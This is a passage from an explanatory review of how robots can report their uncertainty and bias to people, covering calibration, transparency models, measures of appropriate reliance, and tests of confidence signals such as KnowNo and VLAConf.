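# How robots can tell people about their uncertainty and bias, and whether it improves reliance

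## Robot decisions, uncertainty, bias and reliance

Robots that work around people act on incomplete information. Their cameras and other sensors give noisy readings, and the software that turns those readings into movement has learned from limited examples. Some of their decisions are therefore close to guesses, and some of their mistakes affect certain groups of people more than others. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, ask whether a robot should tell people about these limits, how it should do so, and whether people then use it better. These questions now apply in ordinary homes too. By the end of July 2026, a startup was offering cleaning by humanoid robots to selected applicants in San Francisco for $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026).

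### One decision, step by step

A home robot asked to put a fragile vase on a shelf has to sense the room, recognise the vase and the shelf, choose an action and move its arm. TiPToP, a research system built at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *TiPToP*), does these jobs in separate modules, so it is a useful example for showing where each one can go wrong.

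TiPToP first takes one pair of pictures with a camera on the robot's wrist, and software compares them to estimate the distance to each visible point. Reflective surfaces, such as that of a glazed vase, make those distances harder to estimate. The camera also can't see anything hidden behind another object. Senanayake (2024) argues in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* that a robot's model should assign high uncertainty to any area the robot cannot observe, which here would include the back of the shelf.

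Next, a vision-language model (software trained on pictures and text together) labels the objects and turns the request into a goal a planner can use, such as "vase on shelf". It can mislabel an object or misplace its outline. Other software then fills in each object's shape, by default as if it were tightly wrapped in paper. That works for a box, but a vase with a narrow neck would come out fatter than it is.

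The planner ranks possible grips and searches for a sequence of moves without collisions, which may include moving another object out of the way. A grip can score well and still fail, because the pictures don't show the vase's weight or how slippery its glaze is. As the arm moves, TiPToP's controller keeps the hand within 5 mm of the planned path, but errors of less than a centimetre can spoil a grasp. The system captures the scene only once, before the arm moves, so if the vase slips, the arm carries on with the plan.

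Shen and colleagues ran 173 trials and traced each of the 55 failures to a module: 31 to grasping, 13 to errors about an object's shape, 6 to recognition, and 5 to a planner that found no workable plan in time. Small risks also compound. If each of four steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the vase would arrive safely only about 81% of the time.

Many newer robots have no such modules to inspect. A vision-language-action model, a common kind of robot foundation model, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands directly. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the usual design, in which a large pretrained network encodes the scene and the request, and an attached "action head" converts the result into movement. Glare, hidden areas and slippery glaze still cause the same problems, but an engineer can no longer tell which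 stage an error came from. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which covers experiments on a real robot arm, lists this loss of transparency among the drawbacks of the design.

The single-model design has advantages too. π0.5-DROID, which Shen and colleagues used for comparison, took in new images as it worked and could retry a missed grasp. It still succeeded less often, in 55 of 165 attempts compared with TiPToP's 98, though TiPToP's designers ran part of that comparison. The two designs also overlap. Several of TiPToP's modules are learned models, and some single-model systems for humanoids pair a slow reasoning part with a fast controller.

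### Noise, ignorance and unclear requests

Engineers divide a robot's uncertainty into noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which comes from what the robot's model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only their uncertainty about the word's meaning. For robot movement, *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) gives wheel slip and gusts of wind as examples of noise, and situations poorly covered by the training data as a source of ignorance.

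The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a control system that repairs what the robot perceives when observations are corrupted, and adapts how the robot moves when physical behaviour is unexpected. Similarly, a cushion on the floor helps the owner of the vase if the robot slips at random, but if the robot has never handled glazed pottery, it makes more sense for the owner to demonstrate or to carry the vase.

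What counts as noise depends on the model, so the usual summary, that more data removes ignorance but not noise, needs correcting. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model may capture structure in what a simpler one treats as random. For example, a slip that looks random in camera images might be quite predictable if the robot has touch sensors in its fingers.

Second, more of the same data may never remove ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. All the training examples come from one situation, where outcomes are fair coin flips. The question concerns another situation, where a hidden fact J fixes the outcome. The standard accounting splits the uncertainty about an outcome Y, given data D, as follows:

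H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the noise, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew J. The second is the ignorance, the uncertainty that learning J would remove. In Young's construction, the total is one bit, as for a coin flip, and all of it is ignorance. A million more examples from the first situation do not reduce it, but a single observation in the second removes it entirely. Similarly, a robot that has practised only on empty vases may learn very little about carrying a vase full of water from practising on another thousand empty ones.

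A further difficulty lies in the request. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, a paper for a workshop at the field's main conference that March, complain that researchers use these three words interchangeably. They reserve uncertainty for incomplete knowledge, vagueness for concepts without clear boundaries, and ambiguity for expressions with two or more distinct interpretations. Household instructions show the difference:

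| Instruction | Problem | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the toy car from under the table", with the car out of view | Uncertainty: the robot lacks information about the world | Move and look |
| "Pick up the apple on the table", with several apples there | Ambiguity: the words fit more than one object | Ask which one |
| "Clean this table thoroughly" | Vagueness: "thoroughly" has no clear limit | Agree on a standard |

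The first remedy comes from Sun and colleagues; the other two follow from their definitions. An instruction can also have more than one of these problems. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous about the table and vague about the distance. The scheme is based on dictionary definitions and worked examples rather than an experiment, and its categories overlap in places because the paper treats one form of vagueness as equivalent to ignorance. It is still useful for judging what a robot tells people. If a robot reports 50% confidence because an instruction could refer to either of two shelves, its owner can fix the problem with one word. If it reports 50% confidence because it is unsure of its grip strength, it needs a different remedy, and people can't tell from the number alone which problem the robot has.

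### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the robot's estimate, often a percentage, of how likely it is to be right or to succeed. For the vase, the useful estimate is for the whole task. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed so far, so the figure should change as the arm moves.

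Not all robots supply such a number. Some single-model systems pick each movement from a list of options and attach a probability to every option. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the chosen options and use the average as an estimate of the chance of success. The estimate is imperfect because the model learned to predict its next movement, not whether the vase would arrive safely. Other widely used models generate smooth trajectories and, as Huang and colleagues note, provide no comparable probabilities, so researchers have to estimate their confidence another way.

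Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A robot is perfectly calibrated if P(success | confidence = c) = c for every value of c. If a robot reports 80% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds at eight, its confidence matches its success rate. If it succeeds at five, it appears overconfident, and if it succeeds at all ten, it appears underconfident. But ten tasks are too few to tell, because a robot whose true success rate is 80% will complete exactly eight out of ten only about 30% of the time.

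Good calibration alone does not make confidence useful. If a robot reports 80% for all ten tasks, its owner can't tell which two will fail. A second robot might report 95% for the eight tasks that succeed and 85% for the two that fail. This robot is overconfident, since its average confidence is 93% and its success rate is 80%, but anyone who notices the lower figure can step in on the two tasks that would fail. Its confidence is an informative signal because it is higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail.

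Real systems can resemble the second robot. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) examines how well eight models judge their own performance on physical tasks. All eight gave confidence figures that were too high, but the figures generally separated correct judgements from incorrect ones better than chance. The paper warns that passing these raw figures to a human operator could lead to too much trust. Zollo and Zemel suggest that if a robot handling a valuable, fragile object expressed its confidence accurately, a person could reword the instruction or take over before an accident.

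### Bias

Bias is systematic error. Here it mainly means error or worse treatment that affects some groups of people more than others. For example, a robot that misunderstands people with one accent twice as often as everyone else is biased, even if it makes few mistakes overall. Random errors, such as dropping one vase in ten, make a robot unreliable but not biased.

Confidence scores can hide differences in a robot's accuracy between groups of people. Suppose a robot reports 80% confidence for every spoken request, but understands 90% of requests from one group and 70% from another. If both groups make the same number of requests, the robot is perfectly calibrated on average, but its score is too low for the first group and too high for the second. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) finds a similar disparity in a statistical model of survey answers, whose confidence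 exceeded its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for the least affected demographic group and by 11.6 for the most affected.

A system can also be highly confident in individual answers that are wrong because of bias. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tests two commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs, which a social robot could use. Both performed worse on people with Down syndrome than on a comparison group. By the study's count, about 5% of the wrong answers for males with Down syndrome had a confidence of 99% or higher. A robot that acted only on answers with at least 99% confidence would still act on those errors, and its owner would see only that the robot was nearly certain.

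### Transparency, explanation and legible motion

Transparency is the extent to which people can learn what a robot is doing, why, and how well it is likely to do it. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) found that some researchers equate it with predictability, some with users' understanding of the robot's abilities and intentions, and others with the robot explaining its actions.

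An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, such as "I am using two hands because the vase may be heavy." Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, distinguish explanations from interpretability, which shows how the software works internally and is mostly useful to developers. They also warn that explanations from a large language model may sound convincing without reflecting how the robot reached its decision.

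Robots can also inform people through movement. Legible motion lets an onlooker work out the robot's goal early, while predictable motion matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. If two shelves are side by side, a straight reach towards the left one is predictable, but a reach that swings out to the left from the start is more legible because the onlooker can rule out the right-hand shelf sooner.

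Angelopoulos and colleagues built a questionnaire called TOROS to measure robots' transparency. They wrote 64 statements, such as "The robot's behavior is predictable", and asked 322 people to rate them on a seven-point scale after seeing pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. They then used statistical analysis to cut the list to 26 statements in three groups: illegibility, explainability and predictability. Another 901 people answered in English, German or Italian after watching a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving either more or less transparently. The more transparent version scored higher by about two standard deviations, a very large difference, and trust in the robot's performance rose by about 0.7.

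The questionnaire has limits that affect how to interpret later studies. It measures how well people feel they understand a robot, so people who misunderstand it can still give high scores. In the first experiment, changing only the robot's predictability also raised scores for its explanations, so respondents do not separate these qualities as researchers do. The German version fitted the three-group structure less well, and average scores are not strictly comparable across the languages. Participants judged pictures and videos, and none had to decide whether to let the robot act.

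### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the robot, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as whether they follow the robot, leave it to act alone, check it or overrule it. People's reliance often doesn't match their trust. Someone with a bad shoulder may doubt the robot but still let it carry a vase. Another owner may trust it completely but hover nearby because the vase belonged to a grandmother.

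Mazzola and colleagues call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the robot's abilities merit, and undertrust when it falls short. The equivalent terms for reliance depend on what the person does in a particular case:

| | Robot is right (it would place the vase safely) | Robot is wrong (it would drop the vase) |
|---|---|---|
| **Person relies on it** | Appropriate reliance: the vase reaches the shelf | Overreliance: the vase breaks |
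| **Person does not rely on it** | Underreliance: needless checking or effort | Appropriate reliance: the person steps in and saves the vase |

Appropriate reliance means relying on a robot when it is right and not relying on it when it is wrong, so a rise or fall in reliance alone cannot show whether people are doing better. If a robot succeeds in eight tasks out of ten, an owner who always relies on it is right to do so eight times and overrelies twice, while an owner who never relies on it is right twice and underrelies eight times. A warning that only makes everyone more cautious reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. That trade may still be worth making, since breaking an heirloom is worse than wasting a minute.

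The table also sorts cases by outcome, which the owner cannot know in advance. Leaving the vase to a robot with a well-calibrated confidence of 95% may be sensible, but one time in twenty it will still count as overreliance. Formal measures of reliance therefore cover many decisions together. They also need data on behaviour, which questionnaires about understanding or trust don't capture. Someone may read "60% confident", understand it, think better of the robot for reporting its uncertainty, and still let it carry the vase.

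## Why telling users should help, and when it should not

The theoretical case for telling people about a robot's uncertainty has three premises:

1. The robot has a confidence signal that is informative and well calibrated.
2. The person notices the signal and understands it.
3. The person can do something useful about it, such as supervising the robot, taking over or cancelling the task.

If all three conditions hold, the person should rely on the robot more appropriately. If one fails, the others can't make up for it. For example, a perfectly calibrated figure has no effect on reliance if nobody looks at the screen. The signal also has to be strong enough to change what the person would otherwise have done. How strong depends on the value of success, failure and supervision, as an invented example shows.

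### What a signal is worth

Suppose a robot puts away glassware and succeeds at 80% of its tasks. Each success is worth 1 to its owner and each failure costs 5. The owner can also supervise, which costs 0.5 in time and always prevents failure. If the robot's chance of success is p, leaving it alone is worth, on average,

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

Supervising is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whatever p is, so leaving the robot alone is better only when its chance of success is above about 92%.

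An owner who knows only the overall rate of 80% should supervise every time, because leaving the robot alone would be worth −0.2 per task. Now suppose the robot can tell its tasks apart in advance, and accurately reports 95% confidence for two thirds of them and 50% for the rest. The average is still 80%, but the owner can leave the 95% tasks alone, for 0.7 each, and supervise the 50% tasks, for 0.5 each:

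(2/3 × 0.7) + (1/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63

The table compares this with other messages the robot might give.

| Message | What an owner who believes it does | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | Supervises everything | 0.50 |
| "I may be wrong" on every task | Supervises everything | 0.50 |
| 90% on half the tasks, 70% on the other half (accurate) | Supervises everything | 0.50 |
| 95% on two thirds, 50% on one third (accurate) | Supervises the 50% tasks | 0.63 |
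| 95% on every task (false) | Supervises nothing | −0.20 |
| Exactly which tasks will fail | Supervises only those | 0.90 |

The blanket warning "I may be wrong" changes nothing because the robot says it before successes and failures alike, and this owner already knew the robot sometimes fails. It could help someone who had assumed the robot never fails. The 90% and 70% figures are informative and calibrated, but both are below the 92% threshold, so the owner has no reason to act on the difference. If the loss from a failure were only 1, the threshold would fall to 75%, between the two figures, and they would be useful.

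The accurate 95% and 50% figures can also lead to more broken glasses. An owner who used to supervise every task had no breakages, but now leaves the 95% tasks alone and has about 3 breakages in every 100 tasks. That owner is still better off, because the time saved is worth more than the glasses. For an owner who used to leave the robot alone on every task, the same figures cut breakages from 20 in 100 to about 3. A study that counted only accidents could therefore find that accurate figures did harm or good, depending on whether people had supervised the robot before.

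### Where the premises can fail

An informative signal can still mislead people if it is badly calibrated. Suppose the robot reports 99% for the tasks that succeed 95% of the time, and 93% for those that succeed half the time. Both figures are above 92%, so an owner who takes them literally leaves everything to the robot and ends up at −0.2. After the robot breaks enough glasses, the owner may learn that 93% is a bad sign and get back to 0.63, but a new user has no such experience.

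If the failures have no pattern, experience doesn't help either. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which they can't. If every error is random, the best policy is to rely on the system every time if it does better than the person on average, and never if it does worse.

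The second premise, that people notice and understand what they are told, may be the weakest for robots that look or talk like people. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues expect that people won't read about a robot's limits in a manual, and that telling them in person may not work either. Eyes, speech and the ability to move on its own lead people to assume a robot has other human abilities, so one that asks "How are you?" may seem able to understand the answer. If the robot talks about its limits during a task, users may suspect that something has gone wrong. Malle and colleagues base this argument on earlier research and leave it to experiments to determine whether explicit information can correct such impressions.

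Percentages also cause problems. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) point out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small but raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. For the glassware, it would mean one breakage in a hundred tasks instead of five. Chen and colleagues also review evidence that people choose differently when the same probability is described as a chance of loss rather than a chance of success.

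Even someone who understands the percentage may misjudge the risk. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, adopt a definition of overtrust as underestimating the chance that a robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. A confidence figure helps people judge only the chance. An owner who thinks the loss from a breakage is 1, when it is really 5, will leave the robot alone at 80% confidence, even if that figure is accurate and the owner understands it.

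The third premise fails when people have no good response. Supervision always works in the example, but the tasks that are hard for the robot may be hard for its owner too, such as fitting thin-stemmed glasses into a crowded cupboard. Suppose supervision prevents only half of the failures on the 50% tasks. It then raises the success rate on those tasks to 75%, and is worth

(6 × 0.75) − 5 − 0.5 = −1

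That is better than the −2 from leaving the robot alone, but it is still a loss, so the owner does better to cancel these tasks, for a value of 0. With accurate confidence figures, the owner can cancel the hard tasks and leave the rest to the robot, for an average of about 0.47. Without them, the owner can average 0 at best. So when people do badly on the tasks the robot is unsure about, a signal can be worth more than before, provided they can cancel those tasks. If the task has to go ahead, as when a robot is helping a patient out of bed, the signal only saves effort on the easy cases.

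Taking over can also make things worse. If the robot is right half the time on its uncertain tasks and the person would be right only 40% of the time, the person should leave those tasks to the robot, despite its low confidence. Messages also take effort to read and interpret. In the original example, the signal adds a benefit of about 0.13 per task, equivalent to roughly a quarter of the effort of supervising. If each message takes more effort than that, the owner would do better to ignore the messages and supervise everything.

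### Models of trust and transparency

Several models describe how a robot's message should influence a person's action. In the most influential, from a review of research on automation, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), information shapes beliefs, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. More recent data on AI advice also show at most a moderate link between trust and reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire on trust and intended reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with the advice.

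Lee and See mainly recommend that trust match capability, and they describe this match in three parts. They call trust itself well calibrated when it is as high as the machine's abilities merit. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or its ability at a particular moment. With the 95% and 50% figures in the glassware example, the owner can adjust their trust to each task, which a single 80% figure would not allow.

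Lee and See also say that people need to know a machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A confidence figure covers only part of performance. Lee and See suggest that trust based on a single kind of information is easily shaken, which is a reason to give people more than a percentage.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, proposes that people should understand a robot's purpose and general principles of behaviour, its current task and progress, how it analyses information, and what it has detected about its surroundings. He calls this robot-to-human transparency. In his main example, a search-and-rescue robot is heading for mountains where its sensors are worse at detecting signs of life. If its operator knows this, they can send a different machine or a human search party, or carry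 on and expect weaker results. The warning is useful because it concerns a specific condition and the operator has alternatives. Lyons adds robot-of-human transparency, in which the robot shows the information it has about its human partner, such as who is responsible for which job or whether the person is overloaded. He presents the scheme as a proposal and notes that few studies had examined how transparency affects how well people and robots perform together.

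Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, organised the same kind of information by what it helps an operator to do. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, borrows from a theory in which people perceive a situation, comprehend it and project what will happen next. It has three levels:

| Level | What the operator learns | Glassware example |
|---|---|---|
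| 1 | The robot's state, goals and proposed actions | It is about to put a glass on the top shelf |
| 2 | Its reasoning and constraints | The lower shelf is full |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | It has a 50% chance of succeeding |

An operator doesn't always need all three. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. Chen and colleagues don't expect trust to rise with transparency, because someone who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They also identify an outcome that is neither overreliance nor underreliance, in which the operator rightly overrules a mistaken machine but makes a wrong correction. This is likely when the operator is weak on the tasks where the robot is unsure.

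The original model puts uncertainty in level 3, as a property of predictions, but a robot can also be unsure about what it is seeing now. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) updates the model and describes a simulated robot whose display drew halos around icons to show its uncertainty about its surroundings. Researchers in this programme began to test uncertainty as a separate addition to the three levels, written "+U". Participants who saw the halos understood the robot no better than with the three levels alone. In another study, on plans for several unmanned vehicles, people performed best when the display included uncertainty, although they took longer to respond. The updated model also makes transparency two-way, so that people share their goals, reasoning and predictions with the machine.

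Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, describe uncertainty as passing in both directions between person and robot. A person may be unsure what they want, may or may not express that doubt, and the robot may or may not detect it. The robot also has its own uncertainty, which it must express and the person must interpret, so the exchange can go wrong at six points. If someone says "the blue glass, I think" and the robot registers only "the blue glass", it may report 95% confidence in its choice and still fetch the wrong thing. The loop is a conceptual proposal, and they leave open which cues people understand and whether humanlike ones would seem uncanny. They also treat the robot's own uncertainty as directly measurable, without addressing how difficult it is to get a calibrated signal.

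### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers need to measure reliance to find out whether a message improves it, but they have not settled on a measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI advice and found several competing definitions. A common approach is to count how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this doesn't separate reliance from coincidence, since a person whose answer matches correct advice may have already held that view. They therefore ask people to decide before and after seeing the advice, and they count only the cases where the person and the system initially disagreed.

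Suppose a robot and its owner both judge whether glasses are dishwasher-safe, and they disagree about 100 of them. Each question has only two answers, so in every disagreement exactly one of them is right. The owner then either switches to the robot's answer or keeps their own:

| Robot's confidence | Robot right, owner switches | Robot right, owner keeps | Owner right, owner keeps | Owner right, owner switches |
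|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (60 glasses) | 40 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Low (40 glasses) | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| **Total** | **46** | **14** | **16** | **24** |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the system's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the system's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the system's is wrong.

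Relative AI reliance = 46 / (46 + 14) ≈ 77%

Relative self-reliance = 16 / (16 + 24) = 40%

This owner accepts most of the robot's good advice but also gives up most of their own correct answers. Two ratios are necessary because an intervention can raise one and lower the other, as explanations with examples did in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). A single score can hide this problem because it can rise simply when people follow more advice from a system that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

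It may be impossible to reach 100% on both ratios. Someone who has only this robot's confidence to go on does best by switching to its answer whenever its confidence is high and keeping their own whenever it is low. That would give ratios of 80% and 70%, so the owner's 77% is nearly as good as possible and the 40% is poor.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build this comparison into their measure in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their baseline is the score from always following either the robot or the owner, whichever is better overall. Here that is the robot, with 60 correct answers. Their benchmark is the best score possible using all the information available in each case. If the robot's confidence is the only such information, the benchmark is 48 + 28 = 76, so the owner's judgement can add at most 16 correct answers to the baseline.

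The owner actually gets 46 + 16 = 62 right, which is 14 short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues divide this loss in two. The owner switched 70 times, when the ideal was 60. Someone who also switched 70 times, but chose the best cases, would have scored 72. The loss from switching too often, as a share of the possible gain, is therefore

Reliance loss = (76 − 72) / 16 = 0.25

and the loss from switching in the wrong cases is

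Discrimination loss = (72 − 62) / 16 ≈ 0.63

A general warning to trust the robot less could at best recover the smaller loss. The owner can recover the larger one only with help telling cases apart.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this harmed their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the participants' judgement. Researchers can learn little about the quality of a message from a disappointing result in such a study, because the message could hardly have improved anything.

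Both measures suit advice better than physical action, because someone watching a robot arm reach for a glass usually has no plan of their own to compare with the robot's. The method of Guo and colleagues could still be adapted to the choice between supervising the robot and leaving it alone. In the glassware example, the baseline is 0.5 and the benchmark with the accurate 95% and 50% figures is about 0.63, so an owner who averages 0.55 has achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. The calculation requires values for breakages and for the owner's time. Experimenters can set those values through payments, but in a home they vary by owner and by glass.

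## Tests of whether robots know when they will fail

The case for telling users about a robot's uncertainty assumes that the robot has a confidence signal worth reporting. Engineers can test this without users by recording the robot's confidence on many attempts and comparing it with the outcomes. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, because measuring calibration takes hundreds of attempts per model. Fewer tests used real robots, and their results were weaker.

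### Conformal prediction and asking for help

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person what to do. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns confidence scores into a short list of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

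KnowNo's language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then treats the choice as a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Suppose the owner accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 calibration tasks, each with the right answer marked. The method has four steps:

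1. For each calibration task, subtract the model's confidence in the right option from 1. The score is 0.2 if the model gave the right option 80%, and 0.9 if it gave it only 10%.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. In a new task, keep every option that scores 0.75 or less, which means every option with at least 25% confidence.
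4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both options pass, and the robot asks, "The plastic bowl or the metal one?" If it gives the plastic bowl 80%, no other option can pass, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

The 90th score works as a cut-off because, if the new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 places and passing the cut-off. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. For jobs with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration job by the step where the model had least confidence in the right option, so that the guarantee covers the whole job.

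Ren and colleagues tested the method on real robots. In 50 trials, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, some of which the robot did not know. The target was to complete 75% of the trials, and the robot completed 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. However, it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, needed help with 67% of its tasks. With a simpler rule that added up the model's raw probabilities, it needed help with 81% of its tasks to choose the right plan as often.

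*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, so that fewer options pass the cut-off and the robot asks fewer questions.

### What the guarantee covers

The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, which is below the target. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can still fail while carrying it out, for example by dropping a bowl. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects and that the person answers the robot's questions correctly.

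The 90% success rate is an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help. Suppose it asks in 60 tasks out of 100, gets the right answer each time, and acts alone in the other 40. All 10 errors that the 90% rate allows could be in those 40 tasks, which would make the robot wrong in a quarter of them. An owner who assumed the robot was 90% sure whenever it didn't ask would then rely on it too much.

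A robot can also reach its target success rate with poor confidence scores if it asks for help often enough. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, the new model favoured options D and E over A and B. It still reached the 85% target in tests without the physical robot, but needed help with 86% of tasks. Because the success rate in such a system is largely chosen in advance, the number of questions is a better indication of the model's knowledge.

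The true rate also depends on which tasks are used for calibration. With 99 tasks, it will typically be within about three percentage points of 90% for any one set. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a stricter cut-off, so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. Marking the answers for single-step tasks took about an hour and a half.

A bigger problem for a home robot is that the guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks. If a company calibrates a robot in a tidy test kitchen and sells it to a family with cluttered counters and its own names for things, the ranking argument no longer applies and the real error rate could be well above 10%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect calibration tasks in the owner's home, but the owner would have to answer questions for a while before the guarantee applied.

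### Calibration of robot foundation models

KnowNo chooses among written plans, while a vision-language-action model produces movements, so its confidence has to reflect whether those movements will work. Zollo and Zemel tested 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 simulated attempts for each. They grouped the attempts by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate, a measure called expected calibration error. An error of 0.10 means an average gap of 10 percentage points.

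Calibration errors, measured using the models' confidence before the first movement, ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The largest was for OpenVLA on a set of long tasks, where it succeeded 53% of the time. More capable models were not always better calibrated. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of attempts on one task set but had an error of 0.162. Nearly all of that error must be underconfidence, since the model failed too rarely to be overconfident by that much.

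The wording of the instruction also affected confidence. When Zollo and Zemel averaged OpenVLA's confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction, its calibration error on one task set fell from 0.088 to 0.053. Calibration improved less for the other models.

Huang and colleagues tested whether confidence is informative as well as calibrated. They compared several methods, including a trivial one that always reports the average success rate. They measured how well each method ranks failures by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC). This is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen failed attempt as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

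| Method, on simulated tasks | Calibration error (lower is better) | ROC-AUC for failures (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always report the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.50 |
| Simple classifier trained on successes and failures | 0.056 | 0.73 |
| VLAConf, Huang and colleagues' method | 0.062 | 0.88 |

The trivial method has the best calibration but gives the owner no information about the attempt in progress. VLAConf compares the model's internal state with its states at the same stage of successful demonstrations. For example, an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests failure when the robot should already be holding an object. VLAConf then uses a small set of past successes and failures to convert this comparison into a probability.

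Its results on a real arm are less encouraging. Huang and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a signal scores well only if it is both calibrated and informative. The last column below, calculated from their success counts, gives the score for stating each task's overall success rate as the confidence on every attempt.

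| Real-robot task | Successes | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, task's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better than the fixed figure on any of the three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed figure, because that figure uses success rates that nobody would know exactly in advance. Huang and colleagues conclude that their signal remains informative on real robots, but these scores are no evidence that it separated successful attempts from failed ones within a task.

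In simulation, using the signal to decide when to hand over control did raise the success rate. In 300 attempts, a robot that never got help succeeded 88.7% of the time. Briefly handing over to a stronger model in the riskiest 10% of attempts raised this to 94.7%, while handing over in a random 9% gave 89.7%. Handing over in 30% of attempts gave 92.0%, though some of the drop from 94.7% may be chance. The researchers picked the riskiest attempts after recording them in full, which a robot could not do while working. The helper was another model, so the test doesn't show how well a person would have taken over.

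### Detecting failure during a task

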